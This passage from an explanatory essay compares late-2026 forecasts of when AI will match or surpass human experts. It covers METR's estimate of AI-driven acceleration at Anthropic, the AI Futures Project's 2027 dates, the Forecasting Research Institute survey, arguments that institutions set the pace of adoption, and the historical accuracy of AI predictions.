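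METR listed several reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, but automating more of the research could speed it up further. The researchers saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though they had changed their view several times and were not confident in it.

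Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was accelerating the research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

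An acceleration only brings a date much closer if it continues. Take a forecaster who thought in November 2026 that machines were ten years away at the old pace:

| Pace of progress from November 2026 | Ten years' worth of progress complete |
|---|---|
| Back to the old rate | late 2036 |
| Constant at twice the old rate | late 2031 |
| Twice the old rate, doubling again every year | early 2029 |

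METR measured something close to the second row. The forecasters with the earliest dates expect something more like the third.

### How the AI Futures Project reaches 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the AI Futures Project's dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it, even if they were the best in the world. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could do all white-collar work. Every contributor now thinks the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that the second will exist before 2028.

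They started by converting METR's result into the part of the acceleration that AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to date the automated researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
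| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | during 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

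The six methods share much of their evidence, so the fact that they mostly agree is less convincing than it looks. The group names METR's report as its biggest single influence. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR thought plausible, the same conversion gives an AI speed-up of only 1.24-fold.

The last row uses only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In August, even the group's most aggressive version of the full model gave that less than a 4 per cent chance, so the runs that remain have the most extreme assumptions and predict very fast progress. A result this surprising is evidence that AI is moving faster than expected, but also that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May, its forecast dates moved later.

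Readers who broadly share their outlook are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns against expecting superintelligence that year.

### What each date refers to

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind also expect machines to match people soon. On 25 November 2026 Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65. Legg's minimal version can do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do. Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expected machines to reach it within two to three years. One test he has proposed is whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive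 at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects a longer wait, gave his forecast in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has argued that research needs experiments and computing power as well as thought, so automating the thinking would speed it up less than people suppose. METR did not find bottlenecks at Anthropic, which counts against this argument, but its finding covers only the next year and METR expressed doubts about it.

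The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its question requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists.

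The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. The published median date, 2050, assumes that it does happen. Removing that assumption shifts the expert forecast later:

- by 2039: 25 per cent × 0.8 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 50 per cent × 0.8 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 75 per cent × 0.8 = 60 per cent

A forecaster with those numbers would put the probability at 50 per cent only by the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

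| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | a company would keep its AI over the best human researchers | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Legg | AI does the mental tasks people typically can | over 50 per cent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
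| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals, at limited cost, and the panel agrees | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | the same | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The definitions cannot explain most of the difference between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. An AI that beat the best experts at virtually everything would easily beat a 90th-percentile professional at office work. It might stay inside the company that built it, or cost too much at first, but that would explain a delay of a few years at most, and the median forecasts are over twenty years apart.

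Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn and before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel already seems to have been too cautious about the near future. The median expert forecast that the longest 80 per cent time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, more than double the record when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Experts expected the record to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected this in 2028. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached eight hours in about October 2026.

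### Do institutions set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that the date when machines reach a given capability is a poor guide to when life and work will change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because firms must redesign jobs, regulators must write rules, and someone must accept responsibility for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor have compared this with the adoption of electric motors in factories, which took decades to bring much benefit because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the work done in them.

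The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's ability on tasks with checkable answers and its weaker ability on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work supports this view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models that fell short included the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. METR's acceleration estimate rests largely on a similar index, so it may partly measure progress on tasks with checkable answers.

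Forecasters who expect rapid automation have a good reply about institutions, which is that AI research happens inside a few companies that have already reorganised their work around AI. No hospital, court or school has to change before those companies can automate more of it. Mathematics also changed within months once the models were good enough. Patel, who at the start of 2026 thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, gave that as a major reason for now expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. An AI that outperformed every expert could also do much of the reorganising itself, or run new firms with no old habits to change.

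This reply is weaker against the point about open-ended tasks, because choosing which experiments are worth running is itself open-ended. The researchers behind OpenAI's recent models still credited nearly all the central ideas to people. The AI Futures Project expects AI's research taste to improve along with its other abilities. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. If they are right, companies could pass the AI Futures Project's first milestone in 2027 or soon after and still be years from the second.

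Hospitals and schools may adopt AI slowly even if the AI Futures Project is right about capability. A forecast of when a machine first outperforms experts and a forecast of when most employers use one can both be correct even if their dates are decades apart. The AI Futures Project makes the first kind of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's question falls somewhere between the two because it includes conditions on price and availability.

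### The record of AI forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in, and the predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as the rest. In a typical example from 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The paper also found that experts' dates resembled everyone else's, but AI Impacts later reported an error in that comparison.

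Most of the failed forecasts in that record expected progress too early, but many recent ones have expected it too late. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that level by then (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The two groups' forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. One question is too few to judge anyone's skill, but Cotra, who forecast from the cost of training, also assumed much slower algorithmic progress than developers went on to achieve.

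The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Its contributors scored progress at 65 per cent of what their *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. A review on the website Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research was only 17 per cent of the prediction. By November, the group had used METR's estimate to calculate that this speed-up, previously the scenario's worst miss, was five months ahead of schedule, although the two calculations used different evidence.

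*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* asked whether such swings could come with little warning, and a swing of this kind came in November.

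Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but one whose median moves by a year or more every few months should not be confident about a particular year. The writer who plotted the revisions added that anyone who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated progress should therefore choose earlier dates than their models give. The older record of forecasts that were too early is a reason not to move all the way to 2027.

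At least some of the new forecasts can be scored soon, because the AI Futures Project and Legg have given probabilities for events before 2028. Armstrong and Sotala's typical predictor named a date 20 years away, which most readers had forgotten by the time it failed. If no Top-Expert-Dominating AI exists before 2028, a 65 per cent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.42 and a 35 per cent forecast 0.12. If one does, the scores will be reversed.
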